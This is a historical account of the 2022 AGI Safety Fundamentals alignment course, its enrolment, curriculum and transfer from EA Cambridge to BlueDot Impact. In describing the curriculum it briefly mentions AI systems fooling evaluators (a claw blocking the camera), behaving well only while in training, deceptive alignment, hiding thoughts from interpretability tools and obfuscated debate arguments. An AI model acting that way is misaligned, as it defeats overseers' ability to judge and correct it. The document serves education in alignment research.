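# The 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment course and its move from EA Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

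## When the course ran, how many joined, and how BlueDot Impact took it over

AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) was a free online course in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. Each week, participants studied assigned papers, essays and videos and discussed them in a small group with a facilitator who had some knowledge of the field. They finished with a project of their own. EA Cambridge, legally Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, started the course in 2021. It was the Cambridge (UK) group of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. In 2022 the course's organisers founded a separate non-profit, BlueDot Impact, which has run the course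 since and later renamed it AI Safety Fundamentals.

Dewi Erwan, who led EA Cambridge, ran the programme and organised the 2022 round with Jamie Bernardi. Richard Ngo, a former research engineer at DeepMind who by late 2021 worked on OpenAI's policy team, designed the curriculum. In *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi describes working for two years as a machine learning engineer at a sound-recognition start-up, then researching safe AI independently for a time before he met Erwan. Erwan had built prototype courses on several global problems and needed someone to take charge of the one on AI safety. Bernardi had taken four years to reach the front of the field on his own and thought newcomers needed a faster route.

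### Why Cambridge wanted a course

The course grew out of problems with a reading group. In 2020 the only regular activity in Cambridge for people interested in AI safety was a meeting to discuss a paper or blog post. Newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not come back, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. Beginners elsewhere had little more help, and were usually advised to read through the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and criticise alignment work, or to ask a researcher for a call. In November 2020 Erwan discussed the problem with Ngo, who offered to organise the material.

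Some people already in the field saw no need for a course. They had taught themselves from the original sources and thought any serious newcomer could do the same. Bernardi later conceded that people willing to work through the raw material may well be the ones who make good researchers, and that graduates of a course had few places to go next. But he argued that even a strong newcomer loses time drawing up their own syllabus and may miss the best papers. Other critics feared that a course about AGI would attract people to building it. Most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, which gave the organisers some reassurance, though Bernardi admits that this did not satisfy everyone.

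For the 2022 course, EA Cambridge put participants into groups of four to six with similar knowledge of machine learning and AI safety. An optional opening week offered a lecture and exercises for people new to machine learning. Each group then met for 90 minutes a week for seven weeks. The first half of the readings covered reasons for worrying about AGI, and the second half covered technical proposals for making it safe. Participants then had about four weeks for a project, which they presented at a final session.

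Ngo expected the course to be most useful to people with a background in mathematics, computer science or machine learning, but anyone in the world could apply. EA Cambridge offered a separate track in AI governance for people considering careers in policy. Organisers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative designed its curriculum with Ngo's help.

### The two rounds of 2021

EA Cambridge first tried the curriculum between January and March 2021 with ten leaders of local AI safety groups from around the world. Ngo and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger each led a group of five for seven weeks. The trial tested the readings and gave EA Cambridge people who could facilitate later rounds.

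In late May 2021 the organisers opened applications to everyone. Erwan expected about 50 and received 268. (Erwan's retrospective also gives 258, and Bernardi later remembered 230.) Erwan thought lockdowns might explain part of the interest, since many people were looking for things to do online. EA Cambridge recruited 28 facilitators and accepted 168 participants, as many suitable people as it had facilitators for. Erwan believed it had probably turned away many good applicants. The discussions ran for seven weeks from mid-July, followed by an optional four-week project. About 120 participants attended at least three-quarters of their group's meetings.

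### Dating the 2022 round

EA Cambridge announced the next round for January to March 2022 and closed applications on 15 December 2021. The date the groups first met is not on record, but it is very unlikely to have been in the first days of January. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, a follow-up of the participants' careers, reports that two people took two weeks to assess the applications. It also compares what alumni went on to do with their plans "from January 2022". Applicants had stated those plans by mid-December, so the phrase probably refers to the start of the round, which is consistent with the announcement.

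The end date is harder to establish. The course had eight weeks of readings and four of project work, so if it started in mid-January, the final presentations would have been in April, after the advertised months. That length also fits the three months one team member spent working full-time on the round's logistics.

Some participants published their projects later than that. Rauno Arike wrote one on the competing definitions of inner alignment, which is roughly whether a system learns the goal its training was meant to give it. The reference list of a Wikipedia article, in a copy hosted by PrivacyTools, dates the essay to 13 May 2022. Another participant's project, *The limits of AI safety via debate*, is undated, but its main example uses 2022 as the present day. Neither essay establishes when the round ended, because participants could publish whenever they liked and Arike had also written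 the piece for a contest. Both fit a round that finished in the spring.

Neither the organisers' announcements nor BlueDot's published history mentions a centrally run alignment round in summer 2022. The large summer round was in 2021. A facilitator's recollection also weakly suggests that there was no such round in summer 2022. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds mentions taking the course in 2021 and then being offered one group to lead "each iteration" in 2022 and 2023. Somebody could still have taken the course in summer 2022, because EA Cambridge gave its curriculum and guides to any local group that wanted to run its own version, and these groups could choose their own dates.

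Sources number the rounds differently. EA Cambridge called the early 2022 round the third when recruiting for it. BlueDot's follow-up, published in June 2024 and also posted to LessWrong as *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), calls it the second. The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists the "first AI safety course" alongside the organisation's founding. All three labels probably refer to the same round. Leaving out the ten-person trial of early 2021 would make it the second, and counting only from BlueDot's founding year would make it the first. However, BlueDot has not explained its count, and Bernardi has elsewhere called the summer 2021 round the second.

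### How many people took part

The 2022 alignment course received 450 applications, and the organisers made 342 offers, about twice the 168 places of the previous summer. BlueDot put the cost at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total if everyone offered a place is counted.

Nobody kept a reliable record of how many of the 342 people offered places in 2022 attended. Facilitators could report attendance on a form after each session, but mostly did not. The summer 2021 figures suggest that about seven in ten participants attended regularly, and Bernardi has put the course's completion rate nearer 80%. If the 2022 round was similar, between 240 and 275 people completed most of it. That range is extrapolated, and the number of offers is the only 2022 figure based on a count.

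BlueDot's timeline nonetheless gives 400 participants for 2022. Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, an event page, gives the same figure in nearly the same words, so it is hardly independent support. The governance track may well explain the difference of 58, since the 342 offers were for the alignment course alone, but no source gives its size that year.

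Facilitators could explain the gap equally well. Dividing 342 people into groups of four to six gives 57 to 86 groups, and with 57 groups, one facilitator each would bring the total to 399. Or someone may have remembered a round number. The cause of the gap is unknown, so the safer figure for the alignment course is 342 offers.

### From EA Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

By this round, the course had outgrown EA Cambridge, a student and city group with many other projects. Bernardi had planned to keep doing research while organising the course, but demand rose so sharply that the course became his main occupation. He says he founded BlueDot Impact because of that demand.

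The earliest dated event in the handover is a June 2022 grant of $2,009,000 to BlueDot Impact for general support. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists the grant on its website and names Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, as the body that recommended it. Open Philanthropy also refers to its "June 2022 support" in describing a later grant of £300,000. At the exchange rates of the time, the first grant was worth roughly ten times the estimated cost of the 2022 alignment round.

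Both funders classed the money as support for the effective altruism community. In the same month, Good Ventures filed a grant for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, under risks from advanced AI. The difference makes sense because the founders wanted to teach several subjects and had already run a course on alternative proteins (substitutes for conventional meat and other animal products).

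Bernardi dates the founding to August 2022, two months after the award. His co-founders were Erwan and Will Saunter, who had attended the same Cambridge college as Bernardi. Both dates may be right, because a funder can approve money for a team before the team formally sets up its organisation. The name in the June entry may also be a later addition, since the founders were still discussing the name with another organisation called BlueDot in August and September.

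The founders made the new organisation public in the last months of 2022. By 30 November, the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) had introduced Erwan as a co-founder of BlueDot and the previous executive director of EA Cambridge. The stated reason for the split was that a separate organisation would let the team work only on the courses. The founders believed that many capable people wanted to move into work on pressing global problems but hesitated to change careers alone, and that studying with others for several weeks would make the move more likely. They had spent the preceding months consulting experts in teaching, building ways for participants to meet one another, and collecting jobs and programmes for graduates to go on to.

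Readers mostly welcomed the announcement, but one questioned why the founders had chosen the name BlueDot when a biosecurity project already used it. The founders answered that they did not expect serious problems, that people they had surveyed strongly preferred the name, and that they had raised the matter with the other BlueDot before going ahead. A reader then asked whether the other BlueDot had been happy with this or merely told, and another, who worked in biosecurity and knew both organisations, was "a little annoyed".

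In a fuller reply under *Announcing BlueDot Impact*, the founders said that they had consulted advisers inside and outside biosecurity, and that the public mostly knew their work through individual course websites, such as the AGI Safety Fundamentals site. That limited the confusion in 2022, when a participant could take the course and hardly notice the organisation's name, but it helped less in later years. BlueDot Impact still tells visitors to its website that it is neither the Canadian company of that name, which tracks infectious diseases, nor a note-taking app.

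The next alignment round, the first under the new organisation, ran from February to April 2023, starting about a year after the last EA Cambridge round had started. Applications were due by 5 January. The organisers kept the format of eight weeks of reading and online discussion followed by a four-week project, with a curriculum by Ngo. They most wanted applicants who could go into technical alignment research, such as software engineers and students of technical subjects, but expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from other backgrounds.

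By 2026 BlueDot Impact had trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses and moved its headquarters to San Francisco. It had raised $71 million and planned to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

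## What participants read, and how Richard Ngo revised it during 2022

Ngo built the curriculum almost entirely from existing blog posts, papers and lectures. He lacked the time to write much new material, and chose readings that would have helped him most when he was starting out. RAISE, an earlier attempt at an AI safety course, had written its own lessons and failed. In November 2021, someone who had worked on RAISE compared the two projects and attributed their different outcomes mainly to Ngo's use of existing material, and less to money or senior staff.

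### Which version the early 2022 groups read

In October 2021 Ngo published an outline for the coming round, with the key ideas and core readings for each week. He planned to keep editing the full document until shortly before the groups began. The other surviving version is a later copy of that document, with exercises and discussion prompts, which Ngo archived when he replaced it for the 2023 round. It lists papers from late 2022, months after the early 2022 groups had probably finished. So those groups most likely read something close to the October outline, while independent readers and local groups used the later version.

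Most of the changes are hard to date. Someone who summarised the readings between July and early September 2022 noticed the curriculum changing, so Ngo made at least part of the revision that summer.

| Week | October 2021 outline | Archived late 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (optional) | Introduction to machine learning | Same, with a demonstration of an AI model writing a game |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Same, with an essay on abilities that emerge unpredictably as models grow |
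| 2 | Outer and inner alignment | Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Same, with a shorter reading on deception and a new one on control |
| 4 | Behavioural cloning, reward modelling, inverse reinforcement learning | Behavioural cloning, human feedback, AI-written critiques, automated red-teaming |
| 5 | Task decomposition, iterated amplification, debate | Same, with the problem of obfuscated arguments |
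| 6 | Interpretability and mathematical theories of agents | Interpretability only |
| 7 | AI governance | Agent foundations, governance and careers |

The estimated time for the core readings in weeks 1 to 7 also fell, from about 11 hours to about nine and a half in the later version. These totals exclude week 4, because the outline lacks some of its reading times. Roughly a third of the drop came from new time estimates for texts that Ngo kept.

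### Weeks 1 to 3: why AGI might be dangerous

Week 1 covered what AGI means and whether machine learning is heading towards it. Ngo's essay distinguished systems that people must adapt to each task from systems that apply what they have learned to new tasks. *AI Writeup Part 1*, a University of Virginia student's account of the 2022 readings, repeats his comparison between electricity, which people had to adapt separately for each use, and GPT-3, a language model that learned to predict text and could then do many other language tasks.

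Another core reading summarised a forecast based on the computing power needed to train a neural network as large as a human brain. The forecast put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. Ngo advised groups not to spend too long on these dates, because most of the course did not depend on them. The equivalent week of MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a course run by an AI alignment group at MIT, covered trends in AI capabilities and "time-horizon forecasting", which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete.

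Week 2 covered how an AGI might acquire harmful goals. It drew on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour. The October outline divided the problem into outer alignment, which meant writing a reward function that captures what the designers want, and inner alignment, which meant getting the agent to learn that goal. The later version used names for the corresponding failures.

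Reward misspecification occurs when the reward function is wrong, so an agent can score well without doing what its designers intended. In an example from *Ngo et al. The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2023)*, a set of study notes, a robotic claw trained with human feedback to grab a ball instead learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which fooled the people judging it.

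Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward function is right. The agent learns a different goal that happened to earn reward in training, then pursues it competently in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that still avoids obstacles skilfully but travels to the wrong place. Ngo explained in his notes that this can happen because training uses the reward function to adjust the agent's behaviour, but the agent does not consult that function while it acts. He compared this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them caring about other things that had usually helped them do so.

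The new terms came with better evidence. In October the main reading on inner alignment was a largely theoretical 2019 text by Evan Hubinger and others. Langosco and colleagues reported the first explicit experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They showed that the failure can occur in simple agents, but not how common or serious it would be in an AGI. According to one reader's notes on the revised readings, *Week 2*, the failure could be hard to catch because an agent that has lost its abilities fails visibly in tests, while one with the wrong goal may seem to work. By 2026 the topic had moved on to language models, and MAIA's *Week 3* listed experiments on deceptive models as core reading and the Langosco paper as optional.

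Neither failure would have to be catastrophic on its own. To explain how one could lead to catastrophe, Ngo relied on a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. This idea, called instrumental convergence, applies only to systems that pursue goals.

Commenting on the October outline, a reader who had taken the course in 2021 pointed out that an essay on whether humans would build goal-directed agents had become optional, and that the remaining core readings for week 2 took large-scale goals for granted. Before the course, this reader had assumed that any AI trained on an objective would, if it became intelligent enough, try to reshape the world to meet that objective, and had learned only from an essay by Ngo that this did not follow.

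In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote the week 1 forecast summary, proposed "tool AI" as an alternative, which would work like a much more powerful map service. *AI Writeup Part 1* describes it as a system that would present options and leave people to act on them. Bostrom's argument would be much weaker if AGI took that form.

Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question, but said he had struggled to find a satisfactory reading on it. He first thought of using his own essay, then substituted two sections of Joe Carlsmith's report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, which examines what makes an agent goal-directed in a worrying way and why people might build one. The early 2022 groups therefore probably read an argument for the assumption.

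In the later version, Ngo's own 2022 report, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, replaced Carlsmith as core reading, and Carlsmith became optional again. The report argues that training will teach AI systems to represent outcomes and plan towards them, and that they may later learn to behave well only because they know they are in training. It gives a fuller account of how goals could emerge, but the assigned sections seem to have less on whether developers could choose to build systems without goals. Groups could still reach that question through a discussion prompt about when it is useful to describe a chess program as wanting to win.

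Week 3 covered routes to catastrophe. One was an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described two others that could come first. In one, society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. In the other, some systems learn to seek influence for its own sake. The week ended with Christiano's overview of the field. Ngo used its structure for the next two weeks, which covered methods by which an AI learns from a teacher and then methods for building a better teacher.

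### Week 4: learning from people

The October outline covered three main ways of learning from people. In behavioural cloning, a model copies what people do. In reward modelling, people judge an agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains on those predictions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a model infers a person's goals from their behaviour.

Ngo dropped inverse reinforcement learning from the core readings in the later version. His notes suggest he did so because he thought the method could work on tasks that people cannot evaluate only if it had an implausibly accurate model of human irrationality. People make mistakes, so a machine watching someone lose at chess has to decide whether they wanted to lose or played badly, and many combinations of preferences and biases fit the same behaviour. In an essay added to that version, Christiano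 also argued that inferring human values would remain hard. The topic returned in the 2023 successor, where BlueDot's *Resources* include two readings on it but cover human feedback much more.

Ngo filled the space with three readings on recent work with language models. The first described how OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make its models follow instructions. In the second, researchers trained models to write critiques that helped people notice flaws in a text. The third covered automated red-teaming, in which one language model searches for inputs that make another misbehave.

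Ngo presented these methods as a trade-off. Behavioural cloning gives a model the least incentive to misbehave, but is the hardest to push beyond human ability. RLHF can reward a good solution that nobody expected, but it can also reward a trick that fools the evaluator, as it did with the claw. *Let's Compare Notes*, written by a newcomer working through the readings alone, goes further, arguing that human feedback creates an illusion of alignment that will break once people can no longer assess an AI's plans. The claw example gives this worry some support, but doesn't show whether better supervision could fix the problem. MIT's course still treats the question as open. MAIA's *Week 2* assigns the instruction-following work alongside a 2024 paper on models that learn through RLHF to mislead people.

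### Week 5: supervising work that people cannot check

Week 5 took up that problem. In the later version, a participant had just under two hours of core reading, starting with an OpenAI project on summarising books. Few people have time to read a whole book to check one summary, so the researchers had a model summarise short passages, then summarise those summaries, and so on until it had covered the book. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, uses the same example in its textbook to explain how task decomposition helps people give a model better feedback, because they can judge each small step more easily than the whole.

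The next readings extended this idea into iterated amplification. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of an AI model answer the smaller questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Researchers train a new model to produce the combined answer directly.
4. The new model replaces the old one as the assistant, and the process starts again with harder questions.

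BlueDot Impact wrote in the 2023 course that the hope is to train "increasingly powerful agents" while people still supervise manageable pieces. An optional reading compared the method to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which searched through possible moves and then trained its network to make the same choices without the search.

The method depends on whether important tasks can be divided up. In one exercise, participants had to find a task where a large team has little advantage over an individual, unlike running a factory, which a team does far better. *Let’s Compare Notes* raises a different concern, that amplification would be too slow to compete with ordinary reinforcement learning. The only experiments in the core readings were small-scale, so participants had little evidence to answer either point.

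In debate, the third method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. The method relies on the hope that "truth is easier to defend than falsehood", in the words of *CAIAC Papers Week 6* (2025), a student's notes on the same paper. Each debater can attack one claim in the other's case, then one claim in the reply, until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. Ngo stressed that, unlike in human debate, an AI loses the whole debate if it makes a single incorrect statement. The judge therefore needs to find only one false claim and doesn't have to understand the entire argument.

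The October outline assigned a short blog post on debate. The later version assigned much of the full paper and added a report on debate's main known weakness, which Beth Barnes and Christiano had described in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater can build a long case from many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, and the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. The debate then never narrows down to a claim that the judge can check, which undermines debate on the hard questions where people would most need it.

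Groups using the later version tried the method during the session by playing OpenAI's debate game. Two players look at a picture and argue about what it contains, one honestly and one dishonestly, in front of a judge who cannot see it. The instructions told the debaters to take turns, make short statements and speak slowly, because otherwise "the honest player wins too easily". The game conveyed the basic idea quickly, but using a picture favours the honest player, since the argument can end with a detail that the judge can inspect. The October outline does not mention the game, so the early 2022 groups may not have played it.

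Ngo told participants that the week 5 methods had weaker experimental support than those of week 4, but that there were better reasons to think they would work on far more capable systems. He said no known technique had both advantages. The 2023 course spent two weeks on the subject, and BlueDot's *Unit 5* paired debate with training on inputs designed to make an AI misbehave. BlueDot has since returned to a single unit, *Unit 4*, which keeps the original amplification and debate papers and adds weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

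### Weeks 6 and 7: interpretability, theory and governance

In October 2021, week 6 covered two attempts to change how people do AI research. One was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The other was the search by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for mathematical theories of how an AI reasons about a world that includes the AI itself.

The later version gave the whole week to interpretability. Participants first saw images showing what individual artificial neurons respond to, then read about circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that build complex features from simpler ones. Another reading described how researchers located particular facts inside a language model and edited them. The last reading traced how AlphaZero, a game-playing program, came to represent human chess concepts as it trained.

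In one exercise, participants considered how a network trained to stop showing an undesirable pattern of thought might learn to do the same thinking in a form researchers cannot detect. Better tools would not necessarily remove this problem. By 2026 researchers could partly trace a language model's reasoning or translate its internal activity into words. MAIA's *Week 6* still ends with interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's argument that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several.

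MIRI's work moved to week 7 under the name "agent foundations". That week had previously covered only governance, and now also included Ngo's guide to alignment careers. To make room, Ngo cut Bostrom's hour-long reading on dangerous technologies and made a survey of governance grants optional. He warned that researchers disagreed about how relevant agent foundations was to systems based on deep learning. In the next round, according to the syllabus that Reynolds reproduces, agent foundations became an alternative to governance, the default topic for week 7.

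### Alignment 201 and MIT's 2026 course

Ngo did not set out to teach programming or machine learning, and referred people who wanted those skills to other courses. In August 2022, *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course* called his curriculum the best resource for a conceptual overview, but said that no course yet introduced students to experimental safety research or had the lectures and assignments of a normal university class. The team behind the new course was promoting its own alternative, but Ngo's description of his course supports the point.

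By mid-October 2022, Ngo had published a follow-up, *Alignment 201 curriculum*, which went deeper into alignment research and was meant to prepare readers to follow current research discussions. He left the technical training to others, and expected readers to know the original curriculum and to have taken courses in deep learning and reinforcement learning, or to have equivalent knowledge. Even so, he advised most people who wanted to work on alignment to get considerably more machine learning experience before reading all of it.

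The nine-week programme covered task decomposition, misgeneralisation and interpretability again at a more advanced level. For weeks 6 and 7, readers chose between agent foundations, the science of deep learning and eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to report what it knows). They finished with a literature review or a research proposal. Ngo released the programme mainly for independent reading and planned a small pilot before turning it into a discussion course. BlueDot's *Alignment 201* still has the same list of topics.

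MIT's course, which has the name that AGI Safety Fundamentals later took, keeps much of the introductory version. MAIA still begins with optional-style preparation in machine learning, then moves from forecasts and misaligned goals to technical methods, governance and careers. It has gone back to the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment", which Ngo used in his October outline. DeepMind's article on specification gaming, a core reading in both of Ngo's versions, is still required. Newer subjects include legal liability and AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is misaligned.

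The format has changed too. For autumn 2026, MAIA planned weekly sections of about ten people, with two facilitators and dinner. Ngo had asked participants to prepare for around two hours before each meeting, whereas MIT's students have no work outside the sessions.

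## Discussion groups, facilitators and final projects

A normal week of the 2022 course took about three and a half hours, with two hours of preparation and a 90-minute meeting. To prepare, participants did the core readings and one exercise of their choice. Ngo told them not to worry if parts of the reading confused them, because the meetings were meant to clear up confusion. The actual workload may have been higher, since participants in the summer 2021 round reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week.

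Facilitators had a guide and, for each week, what BlueDot Impact later called "just a few open-ended prompts", but no lesson plan. For week 1, Ngo suggested asking what the group would do with an AI that could do research as well as a top scientist, but ten or a hundred times faster. Another prompt was to name the most plausible ways in which AGI might never transform the world.

Some facilitators in 2021 had added their own structure. One method was to have everyone spend the first ten minutes writing questions and then vote on which to discuss. Another was to ask a different participant each week to summarise the readings and chair the meeting. Because so little was set in advance, the quality of a session probably depended a good deal on who led it.

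### Matching people into groups

The organisers grouped participants by experience to avoid the old reading group's mix of beginners and experts. In 2021 they ranked everyone by machine learning skill, knowledge of AI safety and career stage. They then matched 15 participants of similar rank with three suitable facilitators and asked them all when they were free. They used a program to look for three weekly times that would each work for five participants and a facilitator.

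The scheduling website showed participants in India one hour of each day instead of 24, and Erwan entered their times by hand. Participants in time zones far from Britain's could not tell which day they were filling in.

The rankings also had a weak basis. The application form asked vague questions, such as what people would like to learn about AI safety. Some applicants wrote at length, while others wrote a sentence. Erwan thought the organisers had probably rejected good candidates because their answers were short.

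For the 2022 course, EA Cambridge kept the matching but wrote a more specific form. Groups met online by default, but it offered to arrange in-person meetings where enough participants lived near each other.

### Finding enough facilitators

EA Cambridge offered each facilitator £800, which they could keep or donate. It wanted people who knew the field but did not require experience leading discussions. In 2021 the training was a one-hour workshop in which facilitators practised handling a difficult conversation.

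Few of the 28 facilitators in 2021 were senior. Eleven had roughly the machine learning background of a computer science undergraduate, and 13 had more skill but no doctorate. Those who answered a survey had read about two-thirds of the core readings before the course began, and spent 2.6 hours a week on the role outside the sessions. At that rate, seven weeks of discussions would take about 29 hours including the sessions, and a payment of £800 would come to roughly £28 an hour.

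Some facilitators, such as Reynolds, were former participants. By leading a group, Reynolds hoped to understand the subject better, practice explaining it and meet possible future colleagues.

In late 2021 Erwan predicted that a shortage of qualified facilitators would limit the next round, and it did. BlueDot Impact says the team sent last-minute messages to people they knew, asking them to lead a group or suggest someone who could. It describes the shortage as a significant barrier to growth.

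No published account gives the number of facilitators in 2022. Five of the 28 facilitators in 2021 led two groups each. If the same proportion had led two groups in 2022, the estimated 57 to 86 alignment groups would have needed about 48 to 73 facilitators.

### The 2021 feedback and the planned fixes

The organisers learned much more about the summer 2021 round than about the next one, partly because 83 of the 168 participants answered a survey afterwards. Respondents rated their facilitators 8.4 out of ten on average, the discussions 7.8 and the readings 7.5. The exercises averaged only 5.7, and many people had skipped them because facilitators never brought them up. People who had dropped out were probably less likely to answer, so these averages may be too high.

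About 83% of respondents felt comfortable speaking in their group. The rest cited reasons such as knowing less than the others or having trouble with the language. Many finished the course still confused about inner and outer alignment, iterated amplification and debate, which were central topics of weeks 2 and 5. Some found the readings too abstract and wanted more about current machine learning.

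The course made 42% of respondents more worried about AI and 5% less worried, while about half did not change their minds. On average, respondents put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68%, up from 57.5% before the course. They gave both figures at the end, so the 57.5% relies on memory.

Some groups had done well, while others had lost all their participants. Erwan published a long list of mistakes, starting with the failure to build a proper team, and explained what the organisers would change. The results in 2022 were mixed.

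| Problem in 2021 | Plan for 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vague application form | Specific questions about experience | Done before applications closed |
| Erwan doing too much alone | A team with separate duties | Bernardi helped run the course, but logistics still took one person three months full-time |
| Slow, error-prone scheduling | Automatic scheduling | Apparently not fully working, since BlueDot lists automatic grouping among its later improvements |
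| Groups that dwindled | Reminders to absentees and quicker regrouping | Hard to do, because most facilitators did not report attendance |
| A short set of governance readings | A full governance curriculum | Done |
| Few social events and no clear ending | More events and a careers fair | Little time for events; no record of a fair |

BlueDot Impact also admits that in 2022 it had "no idea" whether people were doing the readings. Logistics left the team little time to improve the sessions or give extra help to the keenest participants. In 2024 BlueDot was arguing that its newer courses were much better, so it had a reason to emphasize the old one's faults. But Erwan had described several of the same faults in the previous round, before there was a newer course to promote.

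By 2024, participants marked each reading as done on BlueDot's website and logged in to sessions there, so the organisers could see which groups were shrinking and break them up. Part-time and full-time teaching fellows had replaced most of the last-minute recruits. BlueDot chose the fellows after watching them lead a practice discussion, and each facilitated five to ten courses. Running the logistics of a course took about a fifth of one person's working time.

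### Final projects

The capstone was a four-week project at the end of the course. Ngo wanted participants to go beyond discussing other people's ideas and take a first step towards contributing to the field, which he thought was still new enough that there was plenty left to do. He suggested that they spend at least ten hours on the project and write a short proposal, which they could send to their group for comments. They could present unfinished work, and the presentation did not need to be polished. These instructions come from the late 2022 version of the curriculum, so earlier groups may have had slightly different ones.

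Ngo recommended three overlapping kinds of project:

- **Technical practice**, such as training a first neural network or reproducing a published experiment in a simpler setting.
- **Explaining existing work**, such as summarising or criticising one of the readings.
- **New exploration**, such as looking for an unknown property of a language model.

The 2021 projects had divided opinion more than any other part of the course. Respondents rated them 6.6 out of ten on average, and most of the low marks came from people who had not finished a project. Others valued having a deadline, even for work they had already planned to do. The organisers had not explained the projects properly until about week 6, and many participants wanted more time, a partner or more help from someone experienced. One said it would have helped "immensely" to discuss an idea with a coordinator for 15 minutes before starting.

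For 2022, Erwan planned to allow joint and longer projects, arrange more check-ins and perhaps find mentors for some participants. The late 2022 instructions kept the four-week limit but eased it by inviting participants to start larger projects and present them unfinished. This change did not provide any more expert help.

One 2022 participant's personal page, *AI Safety Activities*, describes a project on deceptively aligned agents, which behave well in training while holding a different goal. The participant studied these agents in a toy environment and put the code, results and ideas for further work online. That year, the participant also joined AI Safety Camp, a separate research programme, and worked on how agents could learn to recognise and penalise betrayal by other agents. That work led to a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Because the participant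 joined both programmes in the same year, it is hard to tell how much the course contributed to their research.

*The limits of AI safety via debate* began with a conversation in the author's discussion group about when debate would fail. The author spent about five hours writing it, half the suggested minimum for a project. After it appeared online, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out flaws in the argument, and the author reworked it. Arike's essay on inner alignment, another project from around this time, covered one of the terms that had confused participants in 2021.

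All three authors put their work online, so they are unlikely to be typical. Nobody has published the number of projects that participants completed in 2022. For later rounds, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives completion rates of 17% for February 2023, 36% for March 2024 and 50% for June 2024. The February 2023 round is closest to 2022 in date and format. At its 17% rate, the 342 would have completed about 58 projects, though the true figure could be well above or below that.

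BlueDot had changed the project phase by June 2024, keeping people in their existing groups, giving them templates and examples of good projects, and having them set weekly goals. Jones thought these changes might explain why fewer people dropped out during the project phase, but could not tell which had mattered. The share of submitted projects that BlueDot rated high-quality also rose, from 42% in March to 56% in June. Some participants still complained that 20 hours was too little for a substantial project.

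### What the groups added to the readings

Anyone could read the curriculum without joining the course. A facilitator of the early 2022 governance track later estimated that the curriculum provided about 90% of that course's value, and advised people to start reading instead of waiting for the next round. The facilitator thought this advice would hold even if the share were 50%, but acknowledged that the discussions might have improved since 2022. This is one person's impression, though it draws on experience leading the discussions. A group may have been more useful for the alignment readings, which were more technical.

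The estimate matters less for people who would never finish the readings alone. Bernardi's main evidence for the groups is the course's completion rate of about 80%, compared with around 20% for large open online courses. Part of that gap must come from selection, since EA Cambridge chose its participants, while anyone can enrol in an open course with little commitment. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence of the groups' effect.

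Participants' accounts are consistent with Bernardi's. One person from the 2021 round said they would probably have read most of the material eventually, but the course got them to the most valuable readings months or years sooner. Another thought the largest benefit was being part of a community.

In *Thread*, a forum discussion from May 2023, a participant valued the pressure to do the readings and the chance to be corrected after using a term wrongly. In June 2024, participants told BlueDot much the same and said they had also made useful connections. These accounts don't show how the same people would have done alone, though a reading list can't correct a reader's mistakes. The 90% estimate may be about right for a disciplined reader with knowledgeable friends.

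### A weekend, a summer and a semester

Other people used the curriculum in 2022 without EA Cambridge's groups, and some changed the format a great deal. One group, usually of five people, covered all seven weeks of readings over the weekend of 17 to 19 June. All had some earlier exposure to AI safety. They read weeks 1 to 3 on Friday, weeks 4 to 6 on Saturday and week 7 on Sunday.

The group skimmed each text in a fifth of the time Ngo had suggested, then discussed it for about twice as long as they had read. For a 25-minute reading, they skimmed for five minutes and talked for 11, with extra time if the text was dense. At that pace, the core readings for the whole course would take two to two and a half hours. After each week's material, the group spent ten minutes on its ideas as a whole and took a short break.

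The organisers had planned to work until 6 pm each day but stopped at about 3:30 pm, when everyone was exhausted. On Sunday they set aside another hour and 45 minutes for participants to read whatever interested them most.

Everyone who stayed to the end said they had got what they wanted, although one person would have liked more time to read. The organisers worried most that people would soon forget material they had crammed. They did not report testing anyone later, so the weekend shows that a small, motivated group can get through the course quickly, but not how much they retained. The organisers also thought such a group needed at least one experienced member, because small misunderstandings could pile up with nobody to correct them.

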